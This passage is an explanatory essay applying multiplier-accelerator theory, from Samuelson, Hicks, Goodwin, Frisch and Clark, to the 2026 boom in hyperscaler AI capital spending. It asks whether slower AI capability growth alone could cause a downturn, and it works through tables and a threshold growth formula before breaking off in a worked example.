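# Multiplier-accelerator cycles and AI investment: can slower capability growth alone cause a downturn?

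## AI capital spending and the question to be judged

The multiplier-accelerator model is a theory of how the ordinary working of an economy can produce booms and busts without a war or a banking crisis to start them. The accelerator means that investment depends on the change in demand, not its level. A company buys extra equipment because it expects to sell more than before, so its orders can fall when its sales merely grow more slowly. The multiplier is the ratio of the total change in income to the change in spending that started it. If people spend half of every extra dollar they receive, $100 of new orders becomes $100 of income for one group, $50 for the next, $25 for the next, and so on, for a total of $200 and a multiplier of two. A cut in orders reduces income by the same multiple. Together, these effects mean that slower growth in demand can cut investment, which can then cut demand.

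In the mid-2020s a few American technology companies began spending heavily on chips and data centres for artificial intelligence, and in 2026 they are spending roughly twice as much as the year before. Much of the case for this investment rests on capability growth, the rate at which the best AI models become able to do more, or harder, tasks. If that rate drops but models still improve every year, could the slowdown alone turn the boom into a sharp fall in spending?

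### What the companies spend

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, data centres and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collected the figures for the five biggest US builders from company filings and forecasts up to spring 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the forecasts that four of the five gave with their third-quarter results in October. Oracle's figure in the last column is still from the spring.

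| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan, spring | 2026 plan, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |

The midpoint for 2026 is now about $795 billion, $40 billion more than in spring. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Together they spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

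Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spring total equals 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022, and almost 14% of US private fixed investment, up from about 3%. They warn that these ratios are approximate because the companies' spending is worldwide, while the GDP and investment figures cover only the US.

Microsoft's figures in the table up to 2025 cover fiscal years ending in June, but its October forecast covers calendar 2026, so the increase from $65 billion to $170 billion spans eighteen months. The rough doubling does not depend on this mismatch. Melissa Otto of the research firm Visible Alpha put technology infrastructure spending at $404 billion for 2025 and $790 billion for 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The companies also define capital spending differently. Meta (2026) counts principal payments on finance leases (contracts that work much like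 buying on credit), and Amazon's forecast covers cash spending only.

Not all of this spending is on AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for only about 65% of the company's third-quarter capex. But Amazon (2026) attributes the recent increase primarily to AI: its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over the twelve months to September compared with the year before. The level of capex therefore overstates AI investment, but the change in capex is mostly due to AI, and the accelerator concerns that change.

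In another respect, the five-firm total is too small, because it leaves out Chinese companies and the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI computing. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four neoclouds and Elon Musk's xAI together added $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. The market researcher TrendForce tracks the same five firms plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

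### What the money buys, and who trades with whom

About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, as 陆 (2026) reported from the company's earnings call in *微软最新财报出炉*. These lives are accounting estimates. A chip that still works may be worth replacing sooner if a newer one does the same job for much less electricity, or worth keeping longer if computing is scarce.

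The sellers include the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, server makers such as Dell, memory makers, builders and power suppliers. Dell alone took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers in the three months to July. Higher prices account for a large part of the growth in spending. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow 32% in 2026 and the nine cloud providers' spending to grow 106%. The two figures don't cover the same purchases, but TrendForce lists more expensive server systems, scarce components (especially memory) and advance payments to suppliers among the reasons for higher budgets. Capex in dollars could therefore fall because memory got cheaper, even if companies installed as many machines as before.

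AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy the computing, and ordinary companies rent it through the cloud. The hyperscalers also use it for their own products. Some of it goes to training new models and some to inference, which is running trained models to serve users. Builders and suppliers can also be customers. Amazon's list of customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter includes OpenAI, Salesforce and NATO, but also Meta, a rival builder, and Nvidia, a chip supplier.

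Frontier spending is the capital spending and large computing purchases that go into training and running the most advanced models. It includes both what Amazon pays for a data centre and what OpenAI pays to use one, so adding these amounts together counts some of the same machines twice.

Demand for all this was still growing fast in the autumn of 2026. Sales rose 39% from a year earlier at AWS and 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, while Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

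### Why slower sales growth can cut investment

The machines a company owns are a stock, something one can count on a given day. Capital spending is a flow, so much per quarter or per year. Wachter and Wachter write the link between them in the standard way:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + I

K is the capital stock, δ (delta) is the share of it that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year, and I is gross investment, or all capital spending. The part of I that replaces this loss, δ × K, is replacement investment. The rest is net investment, the only part that increases the capital stock.

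Alphabet's accounts give a rough split between replacement and expansion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter and charged $8.4 billion of depreciation. Depreciation is only a rough guide to replacement, partly because equipment not yet in service isn't depreciated. If it is used as the measure, about five sixths of the spending went to expansion, and Alphabet could for now cut its capital spending by roughly 80% and still maintain its existing capacity. Replacement spending will rise as the servers bought in 2025 and 2026 age.

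Suppose a firm needs one machine for every 100 units it sells, and one machine wears out each year. Its sales keep rising, but more slowly each year.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Machines needed | Extra machines | Replacement | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 10 | | | |
| 1 | 1,400 | 40% | 14 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 36% | 19 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 32% | 25 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
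| 4 | 3,100 | 24% | 31 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 10% | 34 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In year 5 the firm sells more and runs more machines than ever, but its machine orders drop by 43%. The column of machines needed shows the desired capital stock, the amount of equipment a company wants to own given the demand it expects. Orders depend on how much this stock changes each year, so they can fall even while the stock is rising.

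In the early years, sales growth slipped from 40% to 36% and then to 32%, but orders kept rising because a slightly lower growth rate on a much larger business still meant more new machines. Orders fall only if growth slows enough, and how much it must slow depends on how fast the firm was growing and how quickly its machines wear out.

So far the example shows only the accelerator. The multiplier begins when the machine maker, which sold seven machines last year and sells four this year, lays off workers and cancels orders of its own. The people who lose income then spend less. If some of them used to buy the first firm's product, that firm's sales may fall in year 6. It would then need fewer than 34 machines and might order none. If the machine maker's workers and suppliers never bought the product, their lost income doesn't reduce the first firm's sales, and the drop in machine orders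 doesn't lead to another.

### Downturns from inside and from outside

Economists call a downturn endogenous when the system's own workings produce it without an exogenous shock, which is a cause from outside the model, such as a new law, a war or a rise in interest rates. Whether the downturn in the example is endogenous depends on why sales growth dropped to 10% in year 5. Orders for machines had stopped rising the year before, so the incomes of machine makers had stopped rising too. If that held sales back, the downturn was endogenous. If a government tax on the product held them back, the cause was exogenous, but the accelerator would still have turned a modest slowdown in sales into the same 43% drop in orders. A model can therefore correctly explain how a downturn starts without explaining what makes it worse, or the reverse.

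Slower capability growth is partly external to the investment cycle and partly produced by it. For the owner of a data centre, it is an outside event that originates in the AI laboratories. But AI developers make part of their progress by using more computing, so a cut in spending can itself slow capability growth. The answer therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "alone". Read strictly, it means that models improve more slowly while laws, interest rates and lenders' willingness to lend stay the same. Lenders' willingness to lend matters more than it used to because the builders now rely more on borrowed money.

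Spending can also slow for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside firms were late delivering data-centre capacity, and delays like this are not evidence for or against the accelerator.

### Slower growth, a halt and a fall

An AI investment slowdown can mean that capital spending grows more slowly, stops growing, or falls. The firm in the example went through all three. Its orders grew by 20% in year 2 and 17% in year 3, did not change in year 4, and fell in year 5.

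Slower growth is common, and whether growth has slowed often depends on how it is measured. Alphabet's capex rose 26% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and only 14% from the second to the third, but its year-over-year growth rose from 100% to 114%. Even optimistic forecasts include a slowdown. TrendForce expects the nine providers' spending to grow 60% in 2027, down from 106% in 2026, though suppliers' sales would still be rising steeply.

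A halt means that spending stays about level with the year before. This happened in 2023, when the five firms' combined spending went from $155 billion to $150 billion. Even a halt matters for the wider economy, because GDP grows only when spending rises. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP over the year to the end of 2025. If that investment had held steady, most of that contribution would have disappeared.

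Mixing definitions of capital spending can make its growth appear to stop when it has not. Fitzgerald's total for the four largest builders in the first nine months of 2026 is a little over $515 billion. Subtracting that from their full-year forecast of $720–740 billion leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Yet the forecasts of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft each imply more spending in the fourth quarter than in the third. The whole shortfall comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald's third-quarter figure for Amazon includes finance leases, but Amazon's forecast does not, so the apparent halt is probably an artefact.

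A fall in capital spending means fewer dollars spent than in the year before. Amazon's spending fell 17% in 2023, while the group's total barely changed. A missed forecast or a drop in share price does not count as a fall. Alphabet's shares, for example, lost almost 13% the day after it reported record capital spending. Even when spending falls, the world's stock of computing keeps growing as long as gross investment exceeds replacement, as in year 5 of the example.

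There are two questions to judge. The first is whether the accelerator and the multiplier, with realistic numbers for AI, can turn demand that is still growing into a steep drop in capital spending. The second is whether slower capability growth is enough to start such a drop with nothing else going wrong. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because the accelerator might work as described while customers keep buying more and more computing to run models that have nearly stopped improving. Disappointing models might also lead companies to cancel data centres because they expect less from the future, and spending would then collapse for reasons that had little to do with the multiplier.

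## Setting up the multiplier-accelerator model

In the late 1930s the American economist Alvin Hansen was trying to explain why the United States had fallen back into recession in 1937. He built a numerical example in which a temporary rise in spending first raised national income, which then fell without any further outside shock. According to *Samuelson's last macroeconomic model* (Assous, Boianovsky and Dávila-Fernández, 2024), Hansen's protégé Paul Samuelson turned the example into an equation and saw that Hansen had stopped the arithmetic too early. If he had continued, the fall would also have ended, and income would have gone on rising and falling forever.

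Samuelson published the equation in 1939. John Maurice Clark had already described the accelerator in 1917, and Roy Harrod had combined it with the multiplier in 1936, but only in words. With Samuelson's equation, one can calculate the next value of income from the previous two.

### The equation

Households spend a fixed share, a, of the income they received in the previous period:

C(t) = a × Y(t−1)

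C is consumption, Y is income, and t is the number of the period. Companies invest b dollars for every dollar by which consumption has risen:

I(t) = b × [C(t) − C(t−1)]

This is the accelerator. I is net investment, so it can be negative, which means that companies let equipment wear out without replacing all of it. The model also needs some spending that doesn't depend on recent income, such as government purchases. Economists call this autonomous spending. Here it is 1 in every period. Total income is the sum of the three:

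Y(t) = 1 + C(t) + I(t)

Consumption in the previous period was a × Y(t−2), so investment equals ab × [Y(t−1) − Y(t−2)]. Putting both rules into the last line gives

Y(t) = 1 + aY(t−1) + ab[Y(t−1) − Y(t−2)]

and collecting the terms gives Samuelson's equation:

**Y(t) = 1 + a(1 + b)Y(t−1) − abY(t−2)**

If income stops changing, the terms containing b cancel and Y = 1/(1 − a). This is the ordinary multiplier, which equals 2 when a is 0.5. The accelerator changes income's path to that level but not the level. Samuelson thought this partly excused John Maynard Keynes for leaving the accelerator out of his theory of employment.

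### What turns income down

In this example, a = 0.5 and b = 1. Income starts at zero, and outside spending is 1 in every period from period 1 onward.

| Period | Outside spending | Consumption | Investment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 2 |
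| 7 | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | 1.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.938 | −0.063 | 1.875 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.938 | 0 | 1.938 |

Income overshoots its resting level of 2, peaks at 2.5, dips to 1.875 and then converges on 2. In period 4, consumption rises by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, so investment halves. That loss exactly cancels the gain in consumption, and income stops growing. Because income didn't grow in period 4, consumption doesn't grow in period 5. Companies then have no reason to add equipment, so investment drops to zero and income falls for the first time.

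The last term in Samuelson's equation, −abY(t−2), is responsible for this. If income two periods ago was higher, the recent rise in consumption is smaller, so companies invest less. If b is zero, this term disappears and income goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and on towards 2 without passing it.

Nobody in the example runs out of money, workers or machines, a point Samuelson emphasized. He showed that for suitable values of a and b, a boom of this kind could end without the economy reaching full employment or bottlenecks pushing up costs. Earlier writers had mostly supposed that one of these ended it.

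### When income swings, and when the swings shrink

Suppose the gap between income and its resting level changes by a factor r in each period. Then r has to satisfy

r² − a(1 + b)r + ab = 0

The solution contains the square root of a²(1 + b)² − 4ab. If that quantity is negative, no ordinary number will do for r, and income swings above and below its resting level. This happens when

a < 4b/(1 + b)²

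The two solutions for r multiply to ab. When income swings, the size of the swings therefore changes by a factor of √(ab) each period, and they shrink when

ab < 1

In the worked case, ab is 0.5, the factor is about 0.71, and a full cycle takes eight periods. The swings shrink to a sixteenth of their size over each cycle, so after first peaking 0.5 above its resting level, income next peaks only 0.03 above it.

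*Multiplier-Accelerator Models*, an online survey of the theory, works through every combination of a and b. With a held at 0.5, its conditions give these ranges:

| b, when a = 0.5 | What income does after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.17 | Moves smoothly to its resting level |
| 0.17 to 2 | Swings, less and less |
| Exactly 2 | Swings by the same amount for ever |
| 2 to 5.83 | Swings, more and more |
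| Above 5.83 | Runs away without turning |

Hansen had used a = 0.5 and b = 2, which by chance was the only value of b in the table that keeps the cycles the same size. With b at 1.9 they would have died out, and with b at 2.1 they would have grown until income fell below zero.

The equation explains a single downturn well but a long series of similar ones badly. Gottfried Haberler, an economist, admired the 1939 paper but complained that any second-year student with a couple of time lags could construct whatever oscillation he liked. His complaint applies to AI too, because a model that gives a crash at b = 3 and a gentle slowdown at b = 1 isn't evidence for either until somebody has measured b.

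### Why damped cycles need repeated shocks

If ab is below 1, the model has damped cycles, meaning that the swings shrink over time unless something renews them. Yet economies have kept having recessions. Frisch (1933) had addressed this puzzle six years before Samuelson's paper, in *Propagation Problems and Impulse Problems in Dynamic Economics*, by separating the propagation problem, how an economy moves after a disturbance, from the impulse problem, what causes the disturbance. He borrowed an analogy from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, in which a wooden rocking horse is hit with a club and rocks in a way quite unlike the club's movement. The horse's build determines how long each swing lasts and how fast the rocking dies away, and the blow determines how far the horse swings.

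The same division works in Samuelson's equation. Suppose income is at rest at 2 and somebody spends one extra unit, once. Income is then above its resting level by 1, 1 and 0.5 in the first three periods, returns to that level in the fourth, and falls below it by 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125 in the next three. The single burst of spending produces a boom followed by a slump a quarter as deep, and after that it has almost no effect. The effects of separate bursts add up, so a stream of irregular shocks keeps income moving in waves of roughly similar length.

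In Frisch's own, more elaborate model, orders for capital goods depended on the level of consumption and on its rate of change, each project took years to complete, and a growing need for cash held consumption back in a boom. With rough guesses for the numbers, including six years to finish a large project, he found a main cycle of 8.57 years and shorter ones of 3.5 and 2.2 years. The construction time affected these lengths far more than anything else did. The cycles were heavily damped. In three variants he calculated, each swing of the main cycle was only 4–5% as large as the one before, and in another, where the need for cash held consumption back much less, the cycle almost vanished after one swing. Zambelli (2004), in *The Rocking Horse that Didn't Rock*, later argued that Frisch's original set-up doesn't oscillate at all. Small changes to the numbers do make it oscillate, and the distinction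 between impulse and propagation doesn't depend on that model.

Frisch also considered a steadier source of energy, taken from Joseph Schumpeter's theory of innovation. New techniques accumulate more or less continuously, but businesses adopt them on a large scale only in certain phases of the cycle. He pictured a pendulum with a water tank above it and a valve that opened wider on one swing than on the other, so that a constant stream of water kept the pendulum going. An AI cycle could work in a similar way, with models improving at a steady rate while spending on them comes in waves. A fall in spending would then not be evidence that progress had slowed.

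### Cycles that last: Hicks and Goodwin

The British economist John Hicks found the theory of damped cycles and random shocks unconvincing. In a 1950 book, he instead assumed that the accelerator is strong enough to make the swings grow, then added limits that stop them growing forever. Output has a ceiling, because an economy eventually runs out of workers and other resources. Investment has a floor, because gross investment can't fall below zero. Even if companies stop buying equipment, the capital stock can't shrink faster than it wears out.

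Burns (1954) gives a worked example of this mechanism in *Hicks and the Real Cycle*. Output starts at 100. People spend 0.9 of any change in the previous period's output, and companies want to invest twice the previous period's rise in output. Output can't exceed 130, and the capital stock can't shrink by more than 6 a period. A single burst of outside investment, worth 5, starts the cycle.

| Period | Consumption | Investment wanted | Actual investment | Output |
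|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 (outside) | 5 | 105 |
| 2 | 104.5 | 10 | 10 | 114.5 |
| 3 | 113.1 | 19 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 127 | 31 | 3 | 130 |
| 5 | 127 | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| 6 | 124.3 | −6 | −6 | 118.3 |
| 7 | 116.5 | −17.4 | −6 | 110.5 |

Output reaches the ceiling of 130 in period 3 and can't rise in period 4. Because output has stopped growing, companies want no new equipment in period 5, and output falls. From period 7 they have more equipment than they need and can't get rid of it quickly, so the accelerator stops working and the multiplier alone carries output down, by less each period. Once the surplus has worn out, disinvestment shrinks, output turns up and the cycle starts again. Hicks's full version adds outside investment that grows steadily, which ends the slump sooner.

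Hicks did not insist on both limits. In *Short History of the Multiplier-Accelerator Model*, Puu notes that James Duesenberry, reviewing Hicks's book in 1950, saw that the floor alone was enough to keep the swings within bounds. Puu also points out that Hicks let the floor rise with the economy, even though a bigger capital stock depreciates more, so the largest possible yearly loss of capital should grow too. When Puu and his co-authors tied the floor to the capital stock, the model produced a rising trend as well as cycles, without any outside source of growth.

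Goodwin (1951), in *The Nonlinear Accelerator and the Persistence of Business Cycles*, reached a similar result by putting the limits into the accelerator itself. Over a middle range, investment is proportional to the growth of income. It can't exceed what the makers of capital goods can produce, or fall below the level at which no worn-out capital is replaced. The resting point is unstable, so any small disturbance pushes income away from it. Wherever income starts, it ends up in the same repeating cycle, called a limit cycle. Along the way, the capital stock is nearly always too small or too large. This gave economists a way out of what Goodwin called an "unpleasant dilemma" between an economy that explodes and one that only outside forces keep moving. Assous and colleagues describe a 1988 model in which Samuelson, too, eventually produced a limit cycle.

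Sordi simulated Goodwin's equation in *'Floors' and/or 'Ceilings' and the Persistence of Business Cycles* and confirmed that either the floor or the ceiling alone can sustain the cycle. When the floor is tighter, booms are high and short, and slumps are shallow and long. When the ceiling is tighter, slumps are the larger part of the cycle.

Investment in AI equipment has both a ceiling and a floor. Chip and memory production, power supply and construction capacity set the ceiling. The floor is reached when a company invests nothing and its existing equipment wears out. In the third quarter of 2026, with depreciation again standing in for wear, Alphabet's net investment was about $43 billion and could not have fallen below minus $8.4 billion. The company can therefore add computing capacity about five times as fast as it can lose it. In a Goodwin cycle with those limits, a surplus built up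 in one year would take several years to work off, though perhaps fewer if new chips made the old ones not worth powering.

However, Hicks's and Goodwin's cycles need a strong accelerator. If the actual accelerator is weak enough for the swings to shrink, the limits hardly matter after the first boom, and Frisch's account is the better guide. The choice of model matters less for a single boom and bust in AI spending than it did for two centuries of business cycles, because all of these models allow one downturn and differ in whether another follows by itself.

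### Burns's objections, and what AI changes

Arthur Burns, who spent decades measuring business cycles and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, thought Hicks had written an elegant essay about a possible cycle that told readers little about actual ones. He accepted that a company short of capacity will expand and one with idle plant won't, but he rejected the fixed ratio. A factory or a power plant takes months or years to build and lasts for decades, and no company reconsiders its whole capital stock every time sales speed up or slow down. It makes a judgement about the future and has some freedom over when to act. Burns concluded that in the short run, practically all investment in plant and equipment is autonomous in Hicks's sense.

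He also objected to adding all companies together, because total output alone isn't enough to predict investment. For example, two industries might each use half their capacity. In one, a single firm owns everything and has no reason to expand. The other has a thousand firms, some idle and some at full capacity, and the busy ones will build even though the average is only 50%. If use rises to 75% in both industries, the single firm still builds nothing, while investment in the other industry may jump.

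Burns argued that an investment boom ends because it raises building costs and interest rates. Investors who have decided to build wait for prices to fall, while profits shrink at more and more firms even though total profits are still rising. Hicks had treated prices and money as secondary.

Burns himself made some of the replies to his criticism of the accelerator. He allowed that it explains long-run trends in investment, the 15-to-25-year swings in house-building, and some stocks of unfinished goods. He also found that, under simple assumptions, applying it industry by industry instead of to the total would make it stronger at downturns, because many industries stop growing months before the total does. His statistical evidence against the accelerator is separate from these points and concerns the economy of his own time.

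AI investment is also a better case for the accelerator than the factories Burns had in mind. A handful of firms do most of the building, so the industry is closer to his example of a single owner than to his example of a thousand competitors. He conceded that the problem of adding up would vanish if capital could move freely between users, and rented computing comes close to that. An agreement between Meta and AWS, for example, lets one builder's spare capacity cover another's shortage. Servers also come in much smaller units than power stations, and Alphabet expects to use them for six years rather than thirty.

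Burns still seems to me essentially right about foresight, though, and AI strengthens his point. Companies order data centres for demand they expect some years ahead, and new entrants such as xAI began building with no past sales from which an accelerator could calculate investment. A fixed b can at best describe what happens once builders start judging their plans by actual sales.

His point about costs also applies to AI servers, which have become more expensive because memory is scarce. If builders responded by postponing orders, spending would fall. That downturn would be endogenous, because the boom itself had raised prices, but the accelerator would not have caused it.

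### Choices for an AI version

Anyone who applies the model to AI has to decide what Y stands for. For the whole economy it is GDP. For the AI sector the natural candidate is what customers pay for AI computing, but part of that money comes from the builders and their suppliers, since Nvidia and Meta are both AWS customers. Samuelson let investment respond only to consumption, while Hicks let it respond to all output, including investment goods. Puu calls the difference marginal for the model's general behaviour, but it changes the condition for swings to shrink, which is ab below 1 in Samuelson's version and b below 1 in Hicks's. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, swings die out in Samuelson's version and grow in Hicks's. It is safer to count only final users' purchases as the demand that drives the model, and to enter the builders' purchases separately.

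The length of a period can determine whether the model's swings shrink or grow. Suppose each dollar of annual demand needs $3 of equipment. With annual periods, b is 3. A dollar a year is 25 cents a quarter, so with quarterly periods the same equipment gives b = 12. If a is 0.1, then ab is 0.3 in the annual model and 1.2 in the quarterly one, so the swings shrink in the first and grow in the second even though the facts are the same. The quarterly model wrongly assumes that companies notice a change in demand, order equipment and install it within three months. A period should be about as long as that process takes. Frisch guessed that the work on a large plant took place on average three years after planning began. Another drawback of Samuelson's model is that it uses one delay for everything, although households spend their wages much sooner than companies finish buildings. Goodwin gave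 the two delays separate values.

Burns complained that Hicks never said how long a period was, and without that, a forecast can't be checked. Samuelson's eight-period cycle lasts two years if a period is a quarter and eight if it is a year. The length of a period also determines how fast swings grow per year. In Puu's example of growing swings, based on Hicks's version, each swing is more than 50 times the size of the previous one, ten periods earlier, which is unrealistic whatever the length of a period.

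The remaining choice is whether to model the whole economy or one sector. Frisch called these macro-dynamic and micro-dynamic analysis, and warned that either kind needs as many equations as unknowns. In a model of the US economy, a is the share of extra income that people spend, and AI investment is a fairly small part of total investment. In a model of the AI sector, a becomes the share of AI capital spending that returns as demand for AI. This share must be much lower, since electricians and chip engineers spend most of their wages on other things. A common shortcut combines the economy's a with the AI sector's b, which produces very large cycles in a model that fits neither the economy nor the sector.

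A sector version can be written like this:

D(t) = X(t) + f × I(t−1)

I(t) = v × [D(t) − D(t−1)]

D is demand for AI computing, and X is the part of it that doesn't come from AI investment. A share f of each year's net investment returns as AI demand the next year. The capital-output ratio, v, is the dollars of capital needed to serve one dollar of annual demand. Suppose v is 3 and X has been growing by $40 billion a year, but its growth then drops to $20 billion a year and stays there.

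| Year | Growth in outside demand, $ billion | Net investment if f = 0 | Net investment if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 55 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 64 |
| 5 | 20 | 60 | 63 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is general. Slower outside growth halves net investment even without feedback. Feedback then cuts investment by another $18 billion the following year and restores it later. The product fv has the same role as ab in Samuelson's equation, so the swings shrink as long as fv is below 1. With v at 3, they would grow only if more than a third of every dollar of net AI investment came back as AI demand within a year.

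The peak in this table comes from outside demand, which grew more slowly in year 1. If it had kept growing by $40 billion, investment would have stayed at $120 billion. The further fall in year 2 and the recovery in year 3 are self-generated, because nothing outside changed in either year. A common mistake is to call any peak in spending self-generated because the model can produce one. A better test is to run the model again with outside demand on its old path and see whether the downturn still occurs. In Samuelson's example, spending still turns down even though outside spending is 1 from beginning to end.

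## Calculating how much slowing makes investment fall

The sector model includes only net investment, which falls as soon as demand grows by fewer dollars than the year before. But a chip maker also sells replacements, so its total sales can keep rising after net investment has peaked. A debate between two economists about this in 1931 and 1932 leads to a formula for how far growth must drop before total spending falls.

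### Clark's claim and Frisch's objection

In *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*, Clark (1917) applied the accelerator only to new construction and let replacement depend on how much customers buy. He concluded that slower growth in final demand "may" be enough to shrink the demand for capital goods. By 1923 he had dropped the "may" and wrote that equipment makers are "bound, in the nature of the case" to suffer an absolute decline whenever final demand "slackens its rate of growth" (quoted in Chipman, 1998, *The Contributions of Ragnar Frisch to Economics and Econometrics*).

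Frisch took up the point after a lively discussion with Hansen at the University of Minnesota. In *The Interrelation Between Capital Production and Consumer-Taking* (Frisch, 1931), he turned Clark's words into an equation. Dupont-Kieffer (2012), in *The Accelerator Principle at the Core of Frisch's 1933 Rocking Horse Model*, sets out the steps. Frisch assumed that the capital stock is a fixed multiple of consumption, v, and that a fixed share of the stock, d, wears out each year. It follows that

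gross investment = v × (d × consumption + yearly change in consumption)

If consumption keeps rising but by smaller amounts, net investment falls while replacement investment grows. Gross investment, the sum of the two, can then rise or fall, so Clark was wrong to say it was "bound" to fall.

Frisch also objected that one equation can't determine two unknowns, investment and consumption. Nothing in the equation makes consumption slow, so the equation alone isn't enough to prove that a boom must end.

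Clark replied in December 1931. He conceded the mathematics but defended his own version as sound for lay readers, apparently because he thought replacement was a small part of investment. Frisch answered that replacement wasn't small near the peak of investment. If consumption rises and falls in a wave, replacement alone keeps investment rising for a short time after consumption has passed its point of fastest growth. On an eight-year wave, this interval lasts about two months if 10% of equipment wears out each year, and nearly five months if 25% does. In his last contribution, Clark agreed that a full explanation also needed the link from production back to people's purchasing power, and hoped that a mathematical economist would supply it. Frisch's model of 1933 and Samuelson's of 1939 were attempts to do so.

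In *The Acceleration Principle*, Armstrong (1954) accepted Frisch's correction but judged it "of footnote importance" for a whole economy. He argued that one equipment industry might gradually shift from supplying additional machines to replacing old ones without losing sales. A whole economy could hardly do the same at full employment, because its net saving would have to fall to zero. AI equipment is a single industry of this kind, and its products become obsolete much faster than the factories of Armstrong's day, so replacement matters more here than he judged it to for a whole economy.

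### The threshold growth rate

Suppose companies owned 100 machines and expanded to 200 last year. A quarter of the machines wear out each year, so the companies bought 125 last year, 100 to expand and 25 to replace worn-out ones. This year 50 machines wear out. If the companies buy 125 again, they add 75 to their stock, which is growth of 37.5%. If they want to grow by less than 37.5%, they buy fewer machines than last year.

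The general case works the same way. Let K be the desired capital stock before last year's growth, g its growth last year, h its growth this year, and d the share that wears out each year.

Last year's gross investment = K × (g + d)

This year's gross investment = K × (1 + g) × (h + d)

This year's figure is the smaller one if h + d is less than (g + d)/(1 + g). Subtracting d from both sides gives the condition for a fall:

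**h < g(1 − d)/(1 + g)**

The expression on the right is the threshold growth rate. If the desired stock grows more slowly than this, gross investment falls from one year to the next. Machines added last year have started to wear out, which raises this year's replacement by a share d of last year's additions. Gross investment therefore falls only if additions shrink by more than that share. In the example, additions have to shrink by more than a quarter, from 100 to below 75.

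With d at 25%, the formula gives these results:

| Growth of the stock last year | Threshold this year | Change in gross investment if growth halves | Change if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | −6% | −21% |
| 25% | 15% | −6% | −38% |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | −50% |
| 100% | 37.5% | +20% | −60% |
| 200% | 50% | +67% | −67% |

The faster a stock has been growing, the more its growth must slow before investment falls, but the further investment falls if growth stops. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year (d = 0.25), a stock that has been growing at 10% a year must lose about a third of its growth rate before investment falls, while one that has been doubling every year must lose more than three fifths. The growth rate below which gross investment falls is always less than 1 − d, so in this example gross investment can't fall while the stock grows by 75% or more a year, however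 fast it grew before.

Clark's claim was nearly right for the industries he knew. In *Typical Cycle Patterns*, Clark (1934) calculated two thresholds. For goods that last 20 years and whose stock has been growing at 4% a year, output stops rising if growth slows to 3.717%. For cars that last seven years and whose stock has been growing at 10%, the threshold is 8.1%. Slowdowns that small are routine, unlike a drop from 100% growth to below 37.5%.

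Companies that sell AI equipment are paid for gross investment, which includes replacement, so that is the figure to forecast. The most common mistake is to leave out replacement by setting d to zero. The formula then gives a threshold of 50% for a stock that has been doubling, which makes a downturn look easier to start than it is. If growth drops from 100% to 45%, for example, net investment falls by 10% but gross investment rises by 12%.

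### How suddenly growth slows

The threshold depends only on the previous year's growth, so it falls as growth slows. In the following example, the stock starts at 100, a quarter of it wears out each year, and growth drops from 100% to 15% over five years.

| Year | Growth of the stock | Stock at end of year | Gross investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 125 |
| 2 | 60% | 320 | 170 |
| 3 | 40% | 448 | 208 |
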